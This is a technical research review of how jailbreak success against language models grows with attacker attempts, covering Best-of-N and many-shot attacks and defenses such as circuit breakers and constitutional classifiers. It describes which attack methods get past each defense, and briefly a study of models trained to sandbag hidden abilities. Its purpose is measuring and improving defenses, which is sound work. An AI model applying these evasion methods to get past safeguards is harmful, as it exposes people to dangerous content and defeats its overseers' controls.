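In each pair, the model that was harder to break at the start also had a growing advantage as the attacker made more attempts. The models in each pair differ in both intercept and exponent, but the difference in exponent is not large. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of safety training, because the six models differ in size, general ability and how well they read garbled text, which the attack depends on.

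The slopes, measured by the failure rate F(N), also change along each curve. Five of the six curves were steeper between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts than between 100 and 1,000. The local exponent rose from 0.30 to 0.35 for GPT-4o and from 0.10 to 0.15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, in line with the drift that Biroli found on open models. The exception is Claude 3 Opus, whose curve is one of those that the hand-checking artificially flattened at large N.

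Llama 3 8B has no row in the table because its curve did not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the attack succeeding on every request, but Hughes and colleagues report a 94% attack success rate for the model after checking by hand, so a few hard requests may remain in its tail.

### The same requests are hard for different models

The slopes may resemble each other partly because the same requests tend to be hard to break across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each took to break and compared the rankings across models. The rank correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. Repeat runs on GPT-4o mini with new random seeds had correlations of only 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings for models from different developers agreed almost as well as rankings from two runs on the same model.

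The order of requests by difficulty was more consistent across models than the number of attempts each request took. This would be expected if each developer's training made every request harder by some amount but left the most blatant requests hardest and the borderline ones easiest. The shape of the left tail would then depend largely on the mix of requests in HarmBench, and a different mix could change the exponents of all six models.

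The attack stopped at the first success, however, so each broken request supplied only one waiting time, which gives a very rough estimate of its success rate p. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this is why their two methods of estimating the exponent agreed less closely on the jailbreak data than on math problems, where every problem got the full 10,000 attempts.

### The attack also sets the slope

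A model's exponent depends partly on the attacker's method. Hughes and colleagues compared Best-of-N's altered prompts with plain resampling, which resends the same request and relies on randomness in the model's word choices. After 500 attempts, altered prompts had succeeded on about 66% of requests to GPT-4o, against roughly 19% for plain resampling. The figures were about 57% and 2.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 24% and 7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The paper's text swaps the GPT-4o and Sonnet results, but its cost table agrees with the order here.) On log-log axes, altered prompts gave the steeper line for every model.

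Random alterations seem to help the attacker most on the requests with the lowest success rates. That thins the left tail of the success-rate distribution, which raises the exponent. Training that looks strong against a user who repeats a question may therefore fail to cover many similar prompts.

Plain resampling became nearly useless at temperature 0, where the model almost always picks its most likely next word. Its success rate stayed flat as attempts increased on every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Best-of-N lost far less effectiveness because its alterations to the prompt supply randomness even when the model does not. Its success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by between 0.7 percentage points, on Claude 3 Opus, and 27.7 points, on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

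An attacker's success depends mostly on finding a good alteration of the prompt. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet again, the model gave a harmful answer 46% of the time on average, although breaking half of the requests had initially taken 250 attempts. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the prompts worked again only 15% of the time. They found no pattern linking the alterations that worked to the content of the request, so developers have no obvious set of prompts to train against.

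### Adding a jailbreak to every attempt

Attackers can also put a second jailbreak in front of each altered request. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues used a many-shot prompt with 100 examples, which on its own succeeded on 6.3% of requests. For the other models, they used a passage that GPT-4o wrote and refined until it worked across several requests.

The 22-fold reduction for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the start of this reference is probably too low. It is based on the 274 attempts in the paper's introduction, although the introduction also gives the improvement as 28-fold. The appendix lists 218 attempts, which yields 28-fold, and an average elsewhere in the paper also matches that figure.

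For each model, the table shows the success rate of Best-of-N alone after 6,000 attempts and how many attempts the combined attack needed to match it. The last two columns give the slope of −log(ASR) between that number of attempts and 6,000, estimated from the published rates.

| Model | Success rate matched | Attempts with added text | Reduction | Slope, Best-of-N alone | Slope, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
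| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 218 | 28 times | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 149 | 40 times | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 353 | 17 times | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 71 | 85 times | 0.28 | 0.48 |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two lines are nearly parallel, so the added text shifted the intercept in the attacker's favor. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it also made the line steeper. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the combined attack started far ahead but then gained slowly, perhaps because the added text did not help with the hardest requests. Each combined slope is based on only two points, so only the large differences are informative.

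The size of the reductions matters more for a defender. Attackers needed two to six times as many attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet as against GPT-4o, but adding a single reusable prompt cut the number of attempts by a factor of 28. An advantage gained through training and measured against one attack can therefore disappear when an attacker combines two.

### Training that widens the spread

Biroli compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The raw model had been trained only to predict text. This comparison is more direct than one between different companies' finished products, which cannot show what training did to any one of them.

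The measure is again the barrier, E = −log p. Before safety training, the barriers averaged 0.72 across requests, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so an attempt on a typical request succeeded about half the time. Training raised the average to 4.40, which corresponds to a success rate of 1.2%, and the standard deviation to 1.76. Before training, an attempt on a request one standard deviation easier than average was about twice as likely to succeed as an attempt on a request one standard deviation harder. After training, it was about 34 times as likely.

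The trained model's wider spread puts more requests at both extremes than an imaginary model with the same average barrier but the raw model's narrow spread. The cutoff between broken and unbroken requests is log N, which is 2.3 for ten attempts and 6.9 for a thousand. With the wide spread, about 12% of requests have barriers below 2.3, where ten attempts usually suffice. A barrier of 6.9 is only 1.4 standard deviations above average, so about 8% of requests lie above it, assuming a bell curve. With the narrow spread, 6.9 is nearly 8 standard deviations above average, and almost no requests have barriers below 2.3 or above 6.9.

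The table gives the share of requests still unbroken, calculated from the formula in Biroli using the fitted averages and spreads. It also includes two other trained models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B.

| Model | Average barrier | Spread | Unbroken after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 4.40 | 1.76 | 79% | 37% | 7% |
| Same average, raw model's spread (imaginary) | 4.40 | 0.32 | 88% | 30% | 0.02% |
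| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.75 | 1.89 | 50% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.03 | 0.69 | 59% | 4% | 0.002% |

Compared with the trained Qwen model, a hypothetical model with only a shifted intercept resists attacks better at ten attempts, slightly worse at a hundred, and fails by a thousand. Training therefore did more than shift the intercept. At very large N the exponent scales as 1/σ², so the wider spread slows the exponent's growth about 30-fold.

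This result can be reconciled with the many-shot results, in which training did not change the exponent. As derived earlier, a defense that raises every success rate to a power would produce both. It would also multiply the average barrier and the spread by the same factor. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average grew 6.1-fold and the spread 5.5-fold, so assistant training may act roughly like raising probabilities to a power. The evidence is only suggestive, because these factors describe whole populations of requests, and nobody has shown that each request's barrier grew by the same factor.

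The comparison is also between some training and none, so it does not show that further refusal training of a model that already refuses would keep widening the spread.

### Llama and Gemma

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B show the same trade-off in real models. Ten attempts break half of the requests on Llama and 41% on Gemma. The curves cross at a little over twenty attempts, and after a hundred, 14% of requests remain unbroken on Llama, against 4% on Gemma. A tester who made only ten attempts per request would therefore recommend Gemma, even though Llama is safer against a hundred.

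Biroli attributes the difference to the kind of barrier each model has. Part of a barrier stays the same however the attacker alters the prompt, and the rest depends on the alteration. Nearly all of Gemma's average barrier is fixed. In Llama, the part that depends on the alteration is much larger than the fixed part. It also varies greatly from request to request, which gives Llama its wide spread.

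The two developers also trained their models differently. Meta used direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, while Google used reinforcement learning on answers that the model wrote during training. Two models are too few to show whether one method reliably produces wider spreads, and Biroli leaves that question to later work.

Nearly all of Llama's advantage over Gemma comes from a fifth of the requests, the ones hardest to break. The test used 100 requests per model, with 40 alterations per request and 32 answers per alteration, and Llama never gave a harmful answer to ten of its requests. In the fit described earlier, which drops the 20 requests with too few successes, about 4% of requests remain unbroken on Llama after a hundred attempts, compared with 3% on Gemma.

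A more serious problem is how Biroli set the amount of random noise used as the attack. The right amount differs between model families, so Biroli tuned it separately for each trained model until the typical attempt succeeded between 1% and 5% of the time. This tuning largely fixes the average barrier in advance, so the averages of two families are weak evidence of which is safer.

The amount of noise also affects the spread. On the 3B version of Qwen2.5, raising the noise about threefold lowered the average barrier from 6.8 to 3.2 and the spread from 1.60 to 0.55. That drop in spread is as large as the difference between Llama and Gemma. Llama was unusually sensitive to noise, and its median success rate went from zero to 18% when the noise rose by less than a third. At a slightly different noise setting, the two curves might cross somewhere else or not at all.

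This objection doesn't apply to the comparison of Qwen2.5-7B before and after training, because Biroli used the same amount of noise on both versions. The comparison's weakness is the number of requests, which was 100 for the raw model and 400 for the trained one.

Both comparisons also depend on Granite Guardian, the judge whose flags people confirmed only 14% of the time on the 3B model. Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter labels, which require two judges to agree that an answer is harmful, for the two trained Qwen models but not for Llama, Gemma or the raw model. Under Granite alone, the 7B Qwen model has the higher average barrier, 4.40 against 3.07 for the 3B model. Under the stricter labels, the 3B model has the higher average, 7.56 against 6.74. The 7B model has the wider spread under both Granite alone (1.76 against 0.55) and the stricter labels (2.25 against 1.40), so the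 finding about spread is more robust than any ranking of the models by average safety.

### What a short test of a newer model can show

All the models in this section date from 2024, and later training may have produced different curves. A tester who knows a newer model's attack success rate at only one attempt budget cannot tell what it will be at another. For example, the rate after 100 attempts was 66% for Claude 3 Opus and 64% for GPT-4o mini, but by 10,000 attempts GPT-4o mini had the higher rate.

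Attack success rates (ASR) at two attempt budgets are enough for a rough forecast if the tester extrapolates −log(ASR) rather than the failure rate, 1 − ASR. The published success rates for Gemini 1.5 Pro are 7.7% after 50 attempts and 11.1% after 100. On log-log axes, a straight line through the two values of −log(ASR) predicts 45% success after 10,000 attempts, and a line through the two failure rates predicts 31%. The measured rate is 50%. Across the six models, the forecasts from −log(ASR) were all within five percentage points of the measured rates. The failure-rate forecasts were too low by 1 to 19 points, with the largest errors on the models that were hardest to break.

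The axis that gives better forecasts can also make a shift in the intercept look like a change in the exponent, as shown earlier, so the choice of axis depends on the purpose. A good forecast for one model does not show how a defense changed its exponent. A real test limited to 100 attempts would also forecast less accurately than these figures suggest. Hughes and colleagues calculated success rates at small budgets by reshuffling the results of the full run, so the numbers for 50 and 100 attempts already contain information about requests that took thousands of attempts to break.

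## Circuit breakers

Refusal training mostly affects how a model begins its answer. If an altered prompt gets the model past that point, little in the training stops it from finishing. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defense that also covers the rest of the answer. The method, representation rerouting, trains a model so that its internal state changes abruptly when it starts to produce harmful text, regardless of the prompt.

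### The training procedure

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's representation at that layer. Rerouting changes these lists for harmful text and preserves them for everything else. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the steps were:

1. A model without safeguards wrote short harmful requests and answers to them. Zou and colleagues dropped any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they would later test on.
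2. They deleted the requests from part of this set and kept the harmful answers. A request would have put the model in the state that precedes a refusal, and the training needs the state that accompanies harmful writing.
3. They collected a second set of texts to preserve, made up of ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look suspicious, and proper refusals.
4. They ran each text through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model in training, and compared the representations at layers 10 and 20.

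With h for the original representation and h′ for the new one, the two training losses are

rerouting loss (harmful texts) = max(0, cos(h, h′))

retain loss (texts to preserve) = ‖h − h′‖

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the representation of harmful text away from its old direction and stops at a right angle. The retain loss is the distance between h and h′, so reducing it keeps representations of harmless text in place. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α × (1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight α × t/2T, where α is a constant unrelated to the many-shot exponent. Training therefore starts almost entirely with the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. It took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

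To see the effect, Zou and colleagues gave the trained Llama model the opening words of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onward, its representations differed sharply from the original model's before it had generated any text. On another prompt, the representations changed only after a model had started writing. After the change, the answer becomes a refusal or incoherent text.

### Success rates and costs in 2024

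The table shows attack success rates from the original paper, for Llama 3 8B and for Mistral 7B, a model with weaker safety training.

| Attack | Llama, ordinary | Llama, circuit-broken | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
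| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Optimizing the numerical encoding of the input | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average over all ten settings | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

On Llama, circuit breakers reduced attack success tenfold on average, but 26-fold when the attacker wrote the start of the answer and only 2.5-fold for PAIR. Writing the start of the answer gets around the refusal and leaves the harmful content in its usual form. PAIR rewrites the whole request, which may also change how the model represents the answer. Each figure comes from one fixed amount of attacker effort, so none of them gives a slope.

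Circuit breakers reduced Llama's ordinary ability only slightly. Its score on MT-Bench fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8% to 68.3%. Its refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real users changed more, rising from 2.2% to 6.2%. Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% in the same test.

Zou and colleagues also tested a small classifier trained on the unchanged model's representations, which stops the answer if it flags any token as harmful. The better of two such classifiers cut the average attack success rate on Llama from 32.6% to 6.8% over five settings, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The attackers in this test did not know about the classifier.

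### Why the line might tilt

Best-of-N works because every altered prompt gives the attacker a new chance of getting past the refusal. A circuit breaker is supposed to respond to the content of the answer, so if a particular harmful answer always trips it, trying a thousand spellings of the request helps the attacker no more than trying one. Zou and colleagues make this argument, writing that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it.

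A circuit breaker affects success rates in the same way as the output filter described earlier. In this case, p is the chance that one attempt gets a harmful answer from the ordinary model, and r is the chance that the circuit breaker fails to interrupt that answer. The exponent falls only if r is close to zero on so many requests that d, which describes the filter's tail, is smaller than b.

Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker has to keep control through every step of an answer, which gives the defense many chances to act. This is a reason to expect a small d. Suppose an answer has L parts, and the circuit breaker checks each part independently and misses it with probability s. Then r = s^L. If s is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the share of requests with r below x is x^(1/L), so d = 1/L. For a model with b = 0.3, four parts would lower the exponent to 0.25, and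 ten parts would lower it to 0.1.

However, the checks are probably far from independent, because a prompt that hides the harm from the circuit breaker in one paragraph tends to hide it in the next. An attacker may also need only part of the answer. If the first part is enough, then L = 1, d = 1, and the exponent remains 0.3.

### The Best-of-N comparison

Hughes and colleagues ran Best-of-N against the circuit-broken Llama 3 8B. After 10,000 attempts per request, they had gotten harmful answers to 52% of the 159 HarmBench requests, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. They mostly call the ordinary model Llama 3 but once call it Llama 3.1. If it was Llama 3.1, the two models differed in more than the defense.

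They also attacked Cygnet, a commercial model from Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with other defenses, some of them undisclosed. In the 2024 paper, it had completely resisted nine of the ten settings. Standard Best-of-N succeeded on 5% of requests in 6,000 attempts. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that changed the style of the model's answers raised the rate to 67%, though a figure caption in the same paper gives 86%.

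In about 90% of the Cygnet answers flagged as harmful, the circuit breaker tripped and the system printed its notice, but only after harmful information had appeared. Because Hughes and colleagues counted partial information as a success, their test was close to the case with L = 1.

Circuit breaking also changed which requests were hard. The difficulty rankings of requests on the circuit-broken model and on other models had a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.5, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 typically between other models. Some of the drop could come from the 76 or so requests that were never broken, which all tie for last place. But ties may not explain all of it, because attacks also failed on half of the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Hughes and colleagues single out only the circuit-broken model.

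An uneven r would explain the new order, and the unevenness probably comes from how closely each request resembles the training data. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category and carried over best to similar ones. If r depends on this resemblance, it need not be lowest on the requests that the model already refuses most reliably. This is closer to an independent filter than to aligned hardness, so any fall in the exponent would be smaller.

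### Did the exponent change?

On the forum where the team announced its results, Hughes wrote that circuit breaking "changes the exponent a bit" compared with Llama 3. He took this as some evidence that the defense does more than shift the intercept.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the failure measure for ordinary Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law, so the model has no exponent to compare with. On a curve that keeps steepening, even a pure shift makes the slope at a given N look smaller.

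In a hypothetical example, attack success rates against the ordinary model follow a Beta distribution with b = 0.8 and β = 300, which gives 94% success after 10,000 attempts. One defense divides every success rate by 22. Another reduces the success rate to zero for 45% of the requests and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Attempts per request | Success, ordinary model | Success, every rate divided by 22 | Success, 45% of requests impossible |
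|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 11% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 52% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 89% | 54% |
| Slope of −log(ASR) from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

A shift and a plateau both reproduce the published pair of 94% and 52%, so those two figures cannot be used to distinguish them. Dividing every rate by 22 is a pure shift, but it lowers the measured slope from 0.78 to 0.54, which a reader of the chart could fairly call a small change in the exponent. The real Llama curve steepened more than a Beta distribution allows, so a shift could lower its slope even further.

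Hand-checking biases the comparison of slopes, but the direction is unknown. It flattened the ordinary Llama curve at large N, which would make a real difference in slope look smaller. If reviewers also overturned many flags on the circuit-broken model, whose interrupted answers may be hard to judge, its curve would be too flat as well, and the difference would look too large.

With 159 requests, the difference between exponents has a margin of error of roughly ±0.10. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, so even a clear difference could be specific to Llama 3 8B or to one training run.

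The remark is therefore weak evidence that the defense changed the exponent. The comparison does show that the defense made the attack much less successful at 10,000 attempts, and that more attempts still increased its success.

### What a clean test would need

A tester could answer part of the question from the existing data by comparing the effort multipliers at success rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, which both curves pass through. But this would cover only the easier half of the requests, and the exponent at large N depends on the hardest ones.

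Extending the comparison to 94% would take 220,000 attempts at each request, or 35 million in total, if the defense multiplies the attempts needed by 22. A better choice is an ordinary model that still has many unbroken requests after 10,000 attempts, so that its left tail is visible before the defense is added. Mistral 7B would be worse than Llama, since its ordinary version complied with 58% of the requests without any attack.

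The tester would then apply rerouting to that model and change nothing else, using several training runs and preferably several base models. The tester should keep sampling after the first success to estimate p and p × r for each request. Dividing p × r by p gives r for each request, and the distribution of r near zero would show directly whether d is smaller than b.

Partial answers need separate treatment, so a tester could score each answer twice, once counting any harmful fragment as a success and once counting only complete answers. If the argument about repeated checks is right, the exponent should fall more when only complete answers count. Whether this difference matters depends on the harm, because a fragment of technical instructions might help an attacker more than a fragment of an insulting message.

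### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Best-of-N doesn't exploit how circuit breakers work, but researchers who designed attacks around the defense soon found weaknesses. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-examined attacks that optimize the numerical encoding of the input and concluded that the original paper may have overestimated the defense's robustness to them. These attacks require the model's weights, so they matter most for models that anyone can download.

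*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective of GCG, which normally searches for text that makes the model begin with a fixed, compliant opening. Against a circuit breaker, the usual objective raises p but does little for r, because the defense can still interrupt what follows. The new version samples whole answers, has another model score how harmful they are, and searches for text that raises the score. On the circuit-broken Llama 3 8B, this increased the success rate from 2% to as much as 50%, with the attack's other settings unchanged. An attacker can thus undo much of the defense's benefit without more search steps, although each step takes more computation.

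Some prompts seem to avoid the circuit breaker altogether. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) compared the ordinary and circuit-broken Llama models on 50 requests, using attacks that exploit features for controlling the format of a model's output. The defense helped considerably against these attacks alone, but less when they were combined with prompts that, according to the paper, keep the harmful representation from forming. If that explanation is right, the representation depends on the attack, and r can be high for some prompts and near zero for others.

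*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test. It covers 12 defenses, including circuit breakers, and tunes its attacks to each one, using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradients and human testers. Success exceeded 90% against most of the defenses, and the researchers concluded that none was robust. They gave the attacker a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort it took. With a large enough budget, a defense that changes the exponent and one that only shifts the intercept would both fail this test.

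A test on models that hide an ability suggests that circuit breakers best resist attacks that make the same change for every input. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Applying one fixed change to the model's internal representations recovered 99% of the hidden performance. After circuit breaking, the same method recovered nothing, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The paper limits this result to fixed changes and notes that attacks optimized separately for each input do defeat circuit breakers. It also describes the ability as blocked but still present, which is a reason to doubt that p × r ever reaches exactly zero.

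These adaptive tests report attack success at a chosen budget, and none fits a slope. They show that a different attack can raise the whole curve. Repeating them at several budgets, with and without the defense, would show whether the effort multiplier grows or shrinks as an adaptive attacker's budget increases.

### Many-shot prompts

There is some reason to think that circuit breakers might lower the many-shot exponent α. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as the assistant's, and the trained Llama model's representations changed while it was still reading a harmful passage. A many-shot prompt consists largely of harmful text, so a longer one contains more text that could trigger the circuit breaker. Lowering α requires a defense that grows stronger with prompt length.

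The same mechanism could fail if the model stops treating the examples as harmful once there are enough of them, as experiments by Chen and colleagues on Llama and Qwen suggest. Measuring the NLL of harmful answers with and without rerouting at 4, 16, 64 and 256 shots would test this. If the ratio between the two grows with the number of shots, that would mean a lower α.

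## Input and output classifiers

Input and output classifiers screen prompts and answers without changing the protected model. Hughes expected them to change the slope of Best-of-N's power law "significantly", which implies a larger change than circuit breakers had produced.

### How screening works

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system that Anthropic built from two fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads everything the user sends and predicts whether it is harmful. It also blocks prompts that try to set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier might not be able to read a coded answer.

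The output classifier reads only the answer. After every token it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold. The user still sees the text generated before that point. Among 10,000 test attacks, 117 answers already contained harmful information when the output classifier cut them off.

The "constitution" is a written list of what to block and what to allow. A model without safeguards writes example requests and answers from this list, and the developers create more by translating and rephrasing the examples and putting them into the formats of known jailbreaks. Adding examples of permitted topics improved detection by more than 40% at a fixed rate of wrongly blocked requests.

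A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful answers to any one request follow another of the same width. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation could then raise the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.2% to 3%. On a request where the classifier used to miss 10% of harmful answers, it would miss 1.1%, a ninefold improvement. Where it used to miss 0.1%, it would miss 0.002%, a 46-fold improvement. A lower threshold therefore cuts misses by the largest factor on requests where the classifier already misses least, which lowers the local exponent.

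Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongly blocked requests within fixed limits. How often the classifiers block harmless users depends heavily on the subject. They blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions.

Screening also takes computation, because a classifier has to process the same input as the protected model. In a sample of real conversations, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. The two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, even though they were built on a smaller model.

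### Results in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

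The second version covered chemical weapons and added few enough refusals for everyday use. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, even though many of the attacks were of a kind absent from its training. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

A separate test compared the parts of the system on prompts from the bounty program. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. These are single-attempt success rates, so they don't measure the slope.

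*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the first system. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the question. Two such attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The successor system addresses both weaknesses with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

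An exchange classifier takes more compute to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter classifier in front that sends it only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

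| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computation compared with first system | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

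The savings in computation are much better established than the gains in robustness. If the last system had been no better than the first, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

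The number of queries per vulnerability rose 3.7-fold from the first system to the last. This number resembles an effort multiplier, but it measures a different kind of effort from Best-of-N, because red-teamers learn from each refusal and one successful method works on most of the questions. A count of discoveries therefore cannot be converted into a curve of ASR against attempts per request.

### What the prediction requires

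By the rules derived earlier, a classifier's effect on the slope depends on how its miss rate r, the share of harmful answers it lets through, varies between requests. If r is the same for every request, the classifier only shifts the intercept. If it always blocks harmful answers to some requests, the attack success rate plateaus. If its misses are concentrated on requests that are already easy to break, the slope changes. The fall from 86% to under 5% could be entirely a shift in the intercept.

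The miss rate probably varies across requests, because a classifier trained on written rules should be strictest on requests that plainly fall under them. In the bounty program, the hardest of the ten questions was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. But ten questions are too few to show how the miss rate behaves near zero, and some questions were harder for reasons unrelated to the classifiers.

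Unlike refusal-trained models, classifiers also normally return the same verdict every time for the same text, so an input classifier that blocks a prompt once will block it again. If an attacker keeps resending one prompt, r is either 0 or 1 for each request, and attack success plateaus. An attacker who alters the prompt gets a new verdict each time.

Many-shot attacks give another reason to expect a change of exponent. An input classifier reads the whole prompt, and a longer attack contains more harmful examples for it to detect, so its protection could grow with the number of shots. Sharma and colleagues report that none of the successful bounty attacks used many-shot prompting, but they did not measure how success against the classifiers changed with the number of shots.

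### Measurements at one and a hundred attempts

No published study appears to fit attack success against the number of attempts with and without a classifier. In the closest, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on open models. They tested classifiers that screen the prompt and reported attack success at budgets from one to 100 attempts, but did not publish an exponent for these curves.

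One of Zhang and colleagues' attacks put each request into a fixed, code-like format and resent the same prompt 100 times. Against Llama-3.1-8B with WildGuard, an openly available classifier, the attack's success rate was 0.53 times the undefended rate at one attempt and 0.61 times at 100. The classifier let the prompt through for 60 of the 100 requests. A plateau caused by blocking 40% of requests regardless of difficulty would keep this ratio at 0.60 for any number of attempts, close to the measured values.

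This plateau lasts only while the attacker keeps the prompt fixed. With another classifier, Llama Guard 3, the attacker broke 13 requests in 100 attempts using the fixed format, and 57 when also rewording the request each time.

The second attack was the original Best-of-N, which randomly changes spelling and capitalization. Against WildGuard, the ratio of defended to undefended success rose from 0.56 at one attempt to 0.88 at 100. Zhang and colleagues describe this as protection that erodes with more attempts. A pure shift would also move the ratio toward 1, because the defended attack catches up as the undefended one has fewer requests left to break.

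Effort multipliers separate the two explanations better. A Beta distribution that matches the undefended results (11.3% success per attempt, 89 of 100 requests broken within 100 attempts) reaches 78% after about 38 attempts, while the defended model takes 100. The multiplier is therefore about 2.7 at 100 attempts, compared with 1.8 at one attempt, which suggests a slight tilt or a small plateau. But a multiplier that stayed at 1.8 would have given 83 broken requests instead of 78, and a difference of five requests in a hundred is too small to rule out a constant multiplier.

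The classifiers' own verdicts are more informative because they show how much the miss rate varies between requests. The table gives the number of requests for which at least one of the 100 altered prompts got through, and the number expected if the miss rate were the same for every request.

| Classifier | Share of all prompts let through | Requests with at least one prompt let through | Expected with an even rate |
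|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, after standardizing the text | 44.7% | 93 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.6% | 53 | 93 |

Both classifiers are clearly uneven, and Llama Guard 3 is very uneven. If a Beta distribution describes the rates, the tail exponent d is about 0.5 for WildGuard and 0.35 for Llama Guard 3. The same kind of fit gives an exponent b of about 0.75 for the undefended model. Since d is smaller than b in both cases, adding either classifier should lower the exponent at large budgets, as Hughes predicted.

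This estimate has weak points. Each value comes from only two numbers, and the shape of the tail comes from the assumed distribution. The rates cover all prompts, but r concerns only prompts that would have produced a harmful answer. Prompts garbled enough for the classifier to miss may also confuse the model.

The result may also not hold for models that are harder to break. Hughes and colleagues attacked six commercial models and found exponents from 0.26 to 0.49. If a classifier's strictness were unrelated to the model's, a classifier with d = 0.5 would lower none of these exponents, and one with d = 0.35 would lower only those above 0.35. If the same requests were hard to get past both the classifier and the model, all six exponents would fall.

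Another comparison shows that the average miss rate can be a poor guide to how many requests an attack breaks over many attempts. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the fixed-format attack succeeded on 0.23% of attempts against SAGE, a defense that tells the model to judge the request before answering it, and on 4.4% of attempts against Llama Guard 3, about 20 times as often. After 100 attempts, the attack had broken 12 requests under SAGE and 10 under Llama Guard 3.

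Under Llama Guard 3, all the successes came from those 10 of the 100 requests, at about 44 per request. Under SAGE, the 12 broken requests had about two successes each. Many of the other requests probably have success rates just too low to detect in 100 attempts, so more attempts would break them. Zhang and colleagues attribute SAGE's weakness to having the model screen and answer the request in a single output, so that each attempt also draws a new verdict. They recommend screening in a separate step with a fixed verdict, but note that they did not measure how this affects delay or refusals of harmless requests.

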